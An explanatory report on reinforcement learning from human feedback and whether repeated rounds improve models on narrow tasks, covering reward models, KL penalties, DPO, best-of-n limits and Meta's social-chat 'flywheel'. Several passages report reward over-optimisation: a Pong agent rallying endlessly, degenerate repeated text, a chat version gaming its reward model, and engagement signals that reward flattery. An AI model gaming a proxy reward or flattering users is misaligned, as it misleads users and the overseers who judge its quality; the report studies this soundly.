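# Can reinforcement learning from human feedback keep improving a model on narrow tasks without architectural change?

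## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare the model's answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer, and the original model then learns by trial and error to write answers that score highly. Developers use RLHF mostly on language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. They apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers.

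The method is worth using on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for good work, such as summarising. Researchers have long scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE with the judgments of human raters. It agreed with them about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated examples, and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from a model that had learned from human feedback. People can still tell which of two summaries is better, even when they can't say why. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, which Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as a core intuition for why preference data works.

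### One round on a forum post

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI worked on a single narrow task, summarizing posts from the forum site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, and the team began with supervised fine-tuning on these summaries. The resulting model served as both the starting policy (the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability) and the reference model, which stayed fixed so that the team could measure how far the policy later moved from it.

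One post in the data comes from a vet's assistant whose dogs have fleas. She has tried nearly everything, but only a product called Comfortis works, and she worries about its side effects. The policy wrote two summaries. Summary A lists Comfortis among the products fleas are becoming resistant to, which contradicts the post. Summary B is imprecise in places but keeps her question about Comfortis. A rater reads the post and both summaries, then marks on a nine-point scale which is better and how sure they are. Suppose the rater picks B.

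Some choices are harder. On a post about wedding dresses, which the researchers selected as a hard case, four raters preferred a summary with a factual error and three preferred an accurate one that missed the point. Across the training data, raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons, and most were judged by one rater each.

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with a new final layer that outputs one number, r. Training adjusts it so that the gap between two scores matches the choices people make. The link between gap and choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics:

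P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that the rater prefers A. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is about 73%, rising to 88% for a gap of two points and 95% for three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. During training, the loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. For the flea post, a reward model that scores B one point higher has a loss of 0.31. A model that scores A one point higher has a loss of 1.31, and the training step changes its weights to reduce that loss.

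The reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two summaries' scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. Because the scores have no natural zero, Stiennon and colleagues set the average for the human-written summaries to 0. A score of 3 means the reward model predicts that a rater would choose that summary over one that scores 0 in 95% of comparisons.

Now the policy practises. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the whole summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. No person reads these practice summaries. The main runs went through a million of them, roughly fifteen for every human comparison, and this is the reason for having a reward model at all: human judgement is too slow and expensive to supply that many rewards directly. When the policy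 has improved, the team can collect comparisons on its new summaries, update the reward model and train again. Each such cycle is a round. (In practice Stiennon and colleagues did not follow the cycle strictly, and changed their data collection and training as the project went on.)

The policy learns to raise a proxy reward, a number that is supposed to stand for the true reward. On this task, the true reward is how good careful readers would find the summary. When the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, researchers call it over-optimisation. To measure true reward cheaply, many experiments replace the human raters with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores are treated as the true reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the data for proxy reward models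 about a hundredth or a fortieth of that size.

### The objective and its penalty

The policy does not simply chase the score. Training maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

where the expectation runs over the answers that the policy writes. KL divergence measures how far those answers have moved from what the reference model would write. For each answer, take the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and take the natural logarithm of that ratio; the KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's own answers, in units called nats. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the price per nat.

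Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05, and their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended 14 nats from its start. A typical summary from the policy had therefore become about 1.2 million times as probable as before, a factor of about 1.4 per token over some forty tokens. The penalty was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points of reward, the score gap at which the formula predicts that raters would split two to one.

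They give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's answers, which could otherwise collapse into one pattern. It also keeps the policy's text close to what the reward model was trained on, since scores for very unfamiliar text may be worthless. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy without the penalty to continue stories in a positive tone, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward. The policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

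For a fixed reward model and a fixed β, the best possible policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. More training can only bring the policy closer to that optimum, but the optimum may be far from the reference model. At β = 0.05, a one-point difference in score multiplies the odds between two summaries by e^20, or nearly 500 million. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with the calculated optimum on a small model and found a significant gap after two million practice answers, which longer training largely closed.

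### PPO and DPO

All the language-model experiments described so far use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each batch, the policy writes a few hundred answers, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect at each point in an answer. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of the others. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much the policy should change on any one batch, which is separate from the KL penalty on its total distance from the starting policy. This training takes a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for Stiennon and colleagues' larger model.

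*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, that needs neither the reward model nor the practice answers. It rearranges the formula above for the exact optimum so that the reward is expressed in terms of the policy. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The shared term cancels when two answers are compared. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that substituting this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference model and the human comparisons, and that the reference model keeps the KL penalty implicit in the loss.

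If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of summary B and halved that of summary A, the implied scores differ by 0.1 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.14, and the formula gives B a 53% chance of winning. The rater chose B, so minimizing the loss raises B's probability further relative to A's.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates DPO by the difficulty of training a reliable reward model, since a poor one can greatly affect the training that follows. DPO's inventors report results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods, but leave open how over-optimisation shows up without an explicit reward model. The two methods also differ in what they train on, which matters for repeated training. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy generates no new answers during training. With PPO, the policy generates answers throughout, so it can drift into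 kinds of answer that no rater has seen. Both methods can run in rounds if somebody collects new comparisons in between.

### From video games to chat assistants

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed the modern version of the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Raters watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, training a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise. Stiennon and colleagues followed with larger models and closer supervision of their raters. Then Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*,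 applied the same three steps to a broad mix of tasks. They trained GPT-3 on OpenAI customers' requests for stories, brainstorming, answers, rewrites and much else, with summarising making up about 4%, and called the result InstructGPT. Assistants came out of this broader version. Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2 and early versions of Anthropic's Claude as models whose developers reported several stages of RLHF. The earlier single-task work is more relevant to this report's question about narrow tasks than most of what followed.

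### What stays fixed, and what "keep refining" can mean

RLHF changes a network's weights but not its architecture, meaning its layers, their arrangement and the number of parameters. Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT and GPT-3 share an architecture and differ only in the fine-tuning on human data. The reward model gets a new final layer, but it is a separate network that the finished policy does not need to generate answers. RLHF is therefore ordinarily done without architectural change, and the open question is how much changing the weights alone can improve a model on a narrow task.

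A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead of a human judgement. For example, a unit test runs the model's code, or a program compares the model's answer to a sum with the known one. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, but somebody has to read the poem to judge whether it is any good. The distinction is not absolute, because developers also use checks to build preference data, with a correct answer as the preferred one and a wrong answer as the rejected one. But a learned reward model may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes, while a check does not. Long runs of improvement on mathematics or code with verifiable rewards are therefore weak evidence about how long human feedback keeps improving summaries.

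"Keep improving" is also ambiguous. It can mean training for more steps against one reward model, which requires only computing time. It can mean running more rounds, with raters judging what the current version of the model writes. It can also mean collecting more comparisons overall, possibly all of them on answers from an old version.

There are reasons to expect extra training steps, more comparisons and new rounds of feedback to have different effects. Extra steps optimize the model for one fixed proxy reward, including any errors in it. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the feedback at the beginning of training, their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. More comparisons from that early stage would have given the reward model more data on early play but perhaps little on those rallies. New rounds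 let raters judge the behaviour itself, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert describes a small commercial contract for preference data that costs about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly batches.

Many projects change more than one of these at once. Stiennon and colleagues retrained each reward model on every comparison collected up to that point, so later rounds used both newer feedback and more of it, and either could explain a gain. Wolf and colleagues partly separate the two effects. Over four rounds, they train the reward model on all the comparisons so far, on the newest batch alone, or on a sample from every batch with the total size held constant. The training set grows only when they use all the comparisons, so its growth cannot explain an improvement under either of the other two methods.

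## How does preference training raise performance on a narrow task?

On paper, preference training improves a model by changing how often it gives answers that it could already give. This follows from the rule for the best policy under the KL penalty:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Here Z is the rescaling factor, which differs from prompt to prompt.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof that no policy can do better. Call the policy that the rule defines the target. For any policy whatever, the penalised objective can be rewritten as

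β × log Z − β × KL(policy, target)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second penalizes the policy for differing from the target and is zero only when the two are identical.

Suppose the reference model has three possible summaries of a post: a dull one that scores 0, a decent one that scores 1 and a good one that scores 2. It writes them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so its mean reward is 0.35. With β = 1, the multipliers exp(reward/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, and dividing by their sum, 1.75, gives new probabilities of about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Mean reward rises to 0.81 because the model writes the better summaries more often, although the summaries themselves are unchanged.

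The target policy doesn't always write the good answer because the penalty would exceed the reward. Always writing it would earn a reward of 2. But the reference model gives that answer a probability of 0.05, so the policy would be log 20, or 3.0 nats, from the reference model, which leaves −1.0 after the penalty. The target policy moves only 0.25 nats and scores 0.56 after the penalty.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same rule as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. A low prior probability limits the final one. If the good summary had started at 0.005 (and the dull one at 0.745), the same training would have raised it to only about 0.025. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning therefore determine much of what a round of preference training can achieve.

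One experiment comes close to testing whether reweighting is enough to explain the gains. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from the original model, weighted each by exp(reward/β)/Z, and trained the model to imitate the weighted sample, without generating new answers during training. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 90.7% on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and from 55.8% to 62.0% on the harder MATH set. GRPO, a relative of PPO that generates fresh answers throughout training, reached 90.0% and 61.4%. Reweighting the original model's answers was therefore enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning in this experiment. These are single runs, so the small differences between the methods mean little, and the rewards were verifiable rather than based on human preferences.

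### Repeating the update against the same reward

If the trained policy becomes the new reference model and we train again with the same rewards and β = 1, the probabilities become about 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. Multiplying twice by exp(reward) is the same as multiplying once by exp(2 × reward), so a single run with β = 0.5 would have given exactly this result. Shu and colleagues prove that, in general, K exact repeats at β are equivalent to one run at β/K.

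| Updates at β = 1 | Dull | Decent | Good | Mean reward | Equivalent β in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 1.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 0.25 |

(If the reference model stayed fixed at the original, a second run at β = 1 would change nothing, because the policy would already be at its optimum.)

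The gains from the four updates are 0.46, 0.57, 0.37 and 0.16. Shu and colleagues show that as the effective 1/β grows, mean reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards among the policy's current answers. When nearly all the answers score 2, that variance is small and the mean rises slowly. It can approach 2 but never pass it. If two summaries have the same score, their relative frequency stays the same however many times the update is repeated. Repeating the update with an unchanged reward only optimises more strongly for that reward and adds no information about what the raters want.

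In practice, PPO and similar algorithms optimise objectives that only approximate the penalised one, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and the route they take can affect the result. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models on the Reddit summarising task with a gold reward model in place of raters. At regular intervals they reset the reference model to the current policy, and they kept the same reward model throughout. This worked better than weakening the penalty, although by the formula a weaker penalty should do as well. With resets, a model with 1 billion parameters beat the human-written summaries 78.1% of the time, against 62.2% with the best fixed penalty they found. Lowering β step by step during training helped,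 but less than the resets did.

Three of their four models gained from resets, and the fourth did about equally well either way. They attribute the benefit to long training between resets, which moves the policy into regions where small changes in its weights barely change the reward. In their runs, the learned reward model agreed better with the gold reward model in those regions. The resets also took many more training steps. Because resets can improve a model without any new judgements, the formula is an unreliable forecast of any particular run.

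### What a new round adds

In a new round, the raters see answers that used to be rare. In the example, one update raised the good summary's probability from 0.05 to 0.21. Twenty drafts from the original model have a 64% chance of including it at least once, compared with 94% for ten drafts from the original and ten from the updated policy. The effect is larger for rarer answers. An answer that starts at one in a thousand and outscores every alternative by two points reaches about one in 136 after one update at β = 1, and one in 19 after two. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of samples, refreshing the policy between batches makes a good answer more likely to appear, provided that it started with a nonzero probability and outscores the rest. Training for longer on a stored batch can't add answers that the batch lacks.

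Each update also changes which summaries the raters compare. When the original model draws two summaries, the chance of getting the decent one and the good one is 1 in 40, and nearly half the time both are the dull one. The chance of getting the decent one and the good one rises to about 1 in 6 after one update and more than 1 in 3 after two. The raters therefore spend more of their time choosing between the decent summary and the good one, which is the choice that now matters most and the one the first reward model had the fewest examples to learn from.

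New comparisons can also raise the limit on performance. Suppose the reward model scores two good summaries at 2 each. Repeating the training will never make the model favour either one. If raters in the next round prefer one of them by two to one, the Bradley-Terry formula turns that preference into a gap of 0.69 points, and an update at β = 1 doubles the model's odds of producing that summary over the other.

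This works only while the policy's answers still differ. After the fourth update in the table, two drafts from the policy are both the good summary 83% of the time, and comparing identical summaries provides no training signal. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises ordinary sampling as passive because it relies on the policy's own randomness to produce new answers. Variety also falls in practice. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that updating the reference model each round beat a fixed reference by a large margin on mathematics, but that sample diversity fell rapidly.

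### Answers the model never gives

Preference training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, however good it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, shrinks towards zero, the policy puts all its probability on the best answers among those the reference model supports. Drawing new samples during training doesn't add answers to that set.

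Taken literally, this hardly ever applies to a language model, because its output layer gives every token a probability above zero. In practice, the problem arises when an answer is so improbable that nobody will ever sample it.

A more important difference is that the formula treats each prompt as a separate problem, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. If training on the post about the dogs with fleas teaches the policy to keep the poster's question in the summary, it may start doing so for a post about wedding dresses, even if no such summary ever came up in the samples for that post. An answer can therefore become common without being rewarded directly. Whether that ever amounts to a new ability is a separate dispute. The size of the effect is hard to estimate from this evidence because Shu and colleagues' exact results assume a policy that reaches its target on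 every prompt, and their logs don't record how often useful answers appeared for each one.

Sharing weights across prompts can also make a model worse on some of them, whereas in the formula more optimisation never lowers the mean reward on any prompt. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on MATH with a verifiable reward and no penalty, and grouped the test questions by how well the model did on them at the start. On the hardest group, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest group, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% over the same periods.

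### Selecting without training: best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It changes no weights, so any improvement has to come from answers the model could already write.

Its KL divergence from the reference model has a simple formula. Rank every possible answer by the share u of the reference model's answers that it beats. For a single draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n draws, the probability density at u is n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. The logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u over the winning draws is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

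KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original model, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound, although it was commonly believed to be exact. The bound is close only when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-10 picks the better one in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The formula gives a divergence of 1.40 nats, but the true value can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats.

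They also show that best-of-n beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh one wins with probability 1/(n + 1). The table also gives the winner's expected score, in standard deviations above the reference model's mean, assuming normally distributed scores.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate | Expected best score |
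|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 90.9% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 99.99% | 3.85 |

If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten draws is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws adds 0.61. An extra draw helps only if it beats all the earlier ones, which happens with probability 1/n for the nth draw, and scores far above the mean are rare. The expected maximum therefore grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n.

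Training has the same kind of limit. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the reference model's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy can gain more than σ × √(2 × KL) over it, where σ measures the spread of the scores and KL is the policy's divergence from the reference model. Doubling the largest possible gain therefore takes four times the divergence. A better algorithm can't exceed this bound, but the gain can be larger if the reference model occasionally writes something exceptional, which gives its scores fatter tails. The bound holds however many rounds of training produced the policy, as long as divergence is measured from the original reference model.

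Reinforcement learning usually gains less reward than best-of-n for each nat of divergence from the reference model. Best-of-n searches close to the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran it up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats by the formula for best-of-n divergence. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous policy. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of that movement did not increase the reward. Stiennon and colleagues' summariser moved 14 nats, which by the formula corresponds to picking the best of about 3.3 million drafts. That comparison overstates the summariser's improvement because reinforcement learning usually gains less per nat.

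### What narrowness changes

On a narrow task, the reward model only has to learn one standard of quality, while a general assistant's reward model has to score outputs as different as poems and brainstorming lists. Raters can still disagree on a narrow task, but they are judging the same kind of output.

A narrow task also gets denser coverage from the same number of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues used all of their roughly 65,000 comparisons for summarising. If they had spread them over InstructGPT's much broader mix of requests, only about 2,600 would have gone to summarising. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes this effect in a theoretical model through a number p, the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When p is high, prompts share many of their answers, so a comparison made for one prompt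 helps with others. The model's upper bound on the gain depends on p multiplied by the number of comparisons, so raising p tenfold has the same effect on the bound as collecting ten times the data. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure and did not vary it in their experiments, so their model is only a reason to expect narrow tasks to do well.

Ackermann and colleagues also found larger gains on a narrow task than on a broad one. They applied penalised training to the same family of models on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a broad set of instructions. On summaries, a 0.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference answers rose from 16.4% to 54.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's rose from 28.1% to 82.5%. On AlpacaFarm, the same sizes went from 12.8% to 16.9% and from 20.6% to 27.6%. But the summarising runs had over three times as many comparisons, and the two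 tasks used different judges and different reference answers. Any of these could account for part of the difference in gains.

Narrowness also has a drawback. If the prompts are all alike, the policy can learn one template that suits most of them, and the reward model then learns little new from each batch of comparisons. Such a template would fail on unusual prompts, but a narrow collection contains few of them, so raters have few chances to catch the failure.

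## How much have repeated rounds gained in practice?

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one of the longest public records of repeated preference training, describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model for social chat. The model plays characters that people invent and then talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024, and Meta deployed another eight by the end of March 2025, about three to six weeks apart. The task is narrower than a general assistant's, though much broader than summarising a forum post. The paper is Meta's account of its own product, and outsiders cannot rerun tests that depend on Meta's users.

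### One cycle of the flywheel

Each cycle begins with users' conversations with the current model. Meta filters out private and unsafe material, prunes near-duplicates and limits each character to 3% of the sample. Annotators read a conversation with two possible replies and mark the more engaging one, and Meta trains a reward model on their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Meta then creates training examples by rejection sampling, which uses best-of-n to select training data. A model generates several replies to a prompt, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one if its score passes a threshold. Meta fine-tunes the model on these examples, applies a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, and then runs reinforcement learning against the reward model. If the result does well in offline checks, Meta runs a week-long A/B test in which a random group of users, typically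 10% of traffic, gets the new model and a group of the same size keeps the old one.

Fine-tuning starts from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters, and every deployed version had that size. Nie and colleagues describe training each new version from the base model rather than from the previous version's weights, while conversations, comparisons and reward models accumulate between rounds. They don't list the base used for each version, though, and Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, after the dates of all seven pre-launch versions. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 72.3% to 80.3% between V2 and V3 and from 79.5% to 83.2% between V7 and V8. Preferences about social chat are unlikely to teach a model that much general knowledge, so the starting checkpoint or the general training data probably changed as well.

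The 70B model kept its size, but its improvement came partly from larger models. Meta ran the same process on models with 405 billion parameters and used them to help generate candidate replies for rejection sampling. Some of the training examples may therefore have been replies that the 70B model would almost never have produced, and that training on its own samples could not have supplied.

### Eight tests on live users

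Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which the average user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The table shows the change in each against the control group, with approximate 95% margins. It also shows the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's, separately for conversations from the public and from Meta's internal testers.

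| Version | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) | Win rate, public (%) | Win rate, internal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 (±1.3) | 3.5 (±4.4) | 52.2 | 49.7 |
| V9 | 1.7 (±1.0) | 1.4 (±4.5) | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| V10 | 2.1 (±1.2) | 3.8 (±3.5) | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| V11 | 4.5 (±1.0) | 18.2 (±2.5) | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| V12 | 0.1 (±0.4) | −2.9 (±2.7) | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| V13 | 2.1 (±0.6) | 19.4 (±2.3) | 58.8 | 57.3 |
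| V14 | 8.8 (±2.4) | 11.2 (±3.9) | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| V15 | 0.4 (±0.5) | 5.0 (±1.0) | 55.7 | 50.3 |

Six of the eight versions had positive lift in both breadth and depth, according to the figures reported by Nie and colleagues, although their text says seven. V8's breadth lift was slightly negative, and V12's depth lift was clearly negative. In four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14), both lifts were larger than their margins of error. The two best results, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

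The control group in each test used the model then in production, normally the previous version, so multiplying the lifts should give a rough cumulative gain. Over eight rounds, that gain is about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Both totals are probably too high, because an effect measured over one week may not last and a new character model may get extra use just because it is new. Meta also plots its cumulative engagement, but Nie and colleagues caution that the upward trend is not entirely due to model updates.

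The average lift was higher across the last four versions than across the first four after launch, at 2.8% against 2.0% in breadth and 8.2% against 6.7% in depth. Depth lifts fell over the final three versions, from 19.4% to 11.2% to 5.0%, by more than the error margins. But each version changed several things at once, so these three are weak evidence of a trend.

Some of those changes had little to do with refining a skill through feedback. V9 let users ask for pictures, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with a 1.7% breadth lift over text-only chat, which is all of V9's lift. In V10 the model began offering pictures unasked, which they call the main driver of engagement in that version. V11's breadth lift is the first that pictures do not readily explain.

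Meta also changed the algorithm, from online DPO, which applies DPO to newly generated answers, to GRPO. In a test with the same starting checkpoint and data, GRPO gained 1.5% more breadth than online DPO, nearly as much as the median version gained in total.

One comparison comes closer to isolating the value of repeating the cycle. Meta trained two copies of the same checkpoint with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The prompts were the only planned difference, so recent conversations seem to help a good deal even when the judgements behind the reward stay the same.

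The annotators' judgements also became outdated. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the annotators' choice 72.5% of the time on the September batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time on the October, November and December batches. On chats that annotators conducted themselves, its accuracy on later batches was 50% to 51%, about the same as random guessing. Retraining on each new batch restored accuracy on that batch with little loss on the old ones. Nie and colleagues kept their instructions to annotators nearly constant, so most of the decline probably came from changes in the conversations and the models writing them.

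### The version that failed

V12 had the highest reward-model win rate of any version on the public's conversations, 70.7%, but an unusually low one on internal conversations, 43.7%. Real users came back no more often and engaged slightly less, so V12 had over-optimised the proxy reward without improving what Meta cared about. Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted to the user conversations behind the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%.

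Their data give that threshold little support. V14 had the largest breadth lift with a win rate of 68.1%, and V11 also did well at 66.5%. The gap between the two win rates separates V12 from the others much better, at 27 points for V12 and no more than 11 for any other version. But V12 was the only failure, and one case is not enough to validate either rule.

After V12, Meta also kept predictions of user behaviour out of the reinforcement learning step and used them only to help rank examples for rejection sampling, because such predictions can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, users tended to press the thumbs-up button at the end of a conversation, while exchanging compliments and saying good night, so a reward based on it favours flattery. They also skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the reward came to favour long answers over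 useful questions.

### What raters and benchmarks recorded

People may chat for longer because the replies are better, or because a character flatters them or always ends on a question, so higher engagement doesn't by itself show higher quality. However, before launch, Meta had raters compare each version with the previous one without knowing how users would behave. The new version came out ahead every time, with a win rate between 50.2% and 52.5%.

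Those six results, chained together with the Bradley-Terry formula, imply that V7 would beat V1 in about 58% of comparisons. Raters also compared the versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta's win rate rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7, a gain of about the same size. The reward model's win rates for the same six steps ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%, which chain to a much higher figure of about 82% for V7 over V1, though this is rough because Meta updated its reward models along the way. Judged by the raters, the six rounds brought a modest improvement, with no sign that the gains were getting smaller, and the last gain was the largest.

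The paper's headline result is a rise in instruction following from 59.2% to 84.8% on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check. The whole rise came before launch, between V2 and V6, and it only brought the social-chat model close to one Meta already had. Meta's general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B scores 87.5% on the same test, and V14 was still just behind it at 86.7%. Keeping to a character's description is closer to the model's task. As judged by a language model, the share of replies that broke the description fell from 26.6% for V2 to 5.8% for V8, but on a broader set of prompts it fell only from about 27% to 16% across all versions.

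V7 scored below Llama 3.1 70B on all eight general benchmarks that Nie and colleagues list. The largest gaps were on MATH (50.5% against 68.0%) and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises (66.6% against 86.0%). By V14, the MATH score had recovered to 58.7% and the MMLU score had passed Llama's, but the MBPP score had fallen further, to 55.8%. Meta mixed general Llama training data into each version to protect these scores, so they do not show the effect of preference training alone.

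### Earlier rounds, from summaries to Llama

Stiennon and colleagues had earlier used the same pattern of batches and retraining to summarize Reddit posts, with people both providing the training signal and judging the results. Raters preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model did better, winning about 65% of the time after a correction for length. On this task, preference training improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in parameters did. But these scores are for finished models, so they don't measure how much each batch of comparisons added.

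Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimise against a single early reward model by training policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and having raters judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell, until they preferred the summaries of the supervised model that training had started from. The same pattern appeared on a small scale in V12, four years later and with millions of users.

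In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic describe running a new round roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the newest models and compared their answers, and the team used the comparisons to update the reward model and the policy. Because more rounds also meant more data, the team trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one entirely on early data and one partly on comparisons from later rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the second.

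Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, went through five versions of RLHF. The first four used only rejection sampling, and the fifth added PPO. The third version was trained only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions, although it improved overall. Meta then brought back the best samples from all earlier rounds. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta ran six rounds with DPO in place of PPO, collecting new preference data and new supervised examples each time. Both models were general assistants, and their training methods changed along with the data, so they are evidence that developers find further rounds worthwhile, but weaker evidence about any narrow task.

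### Clicks on advertisements

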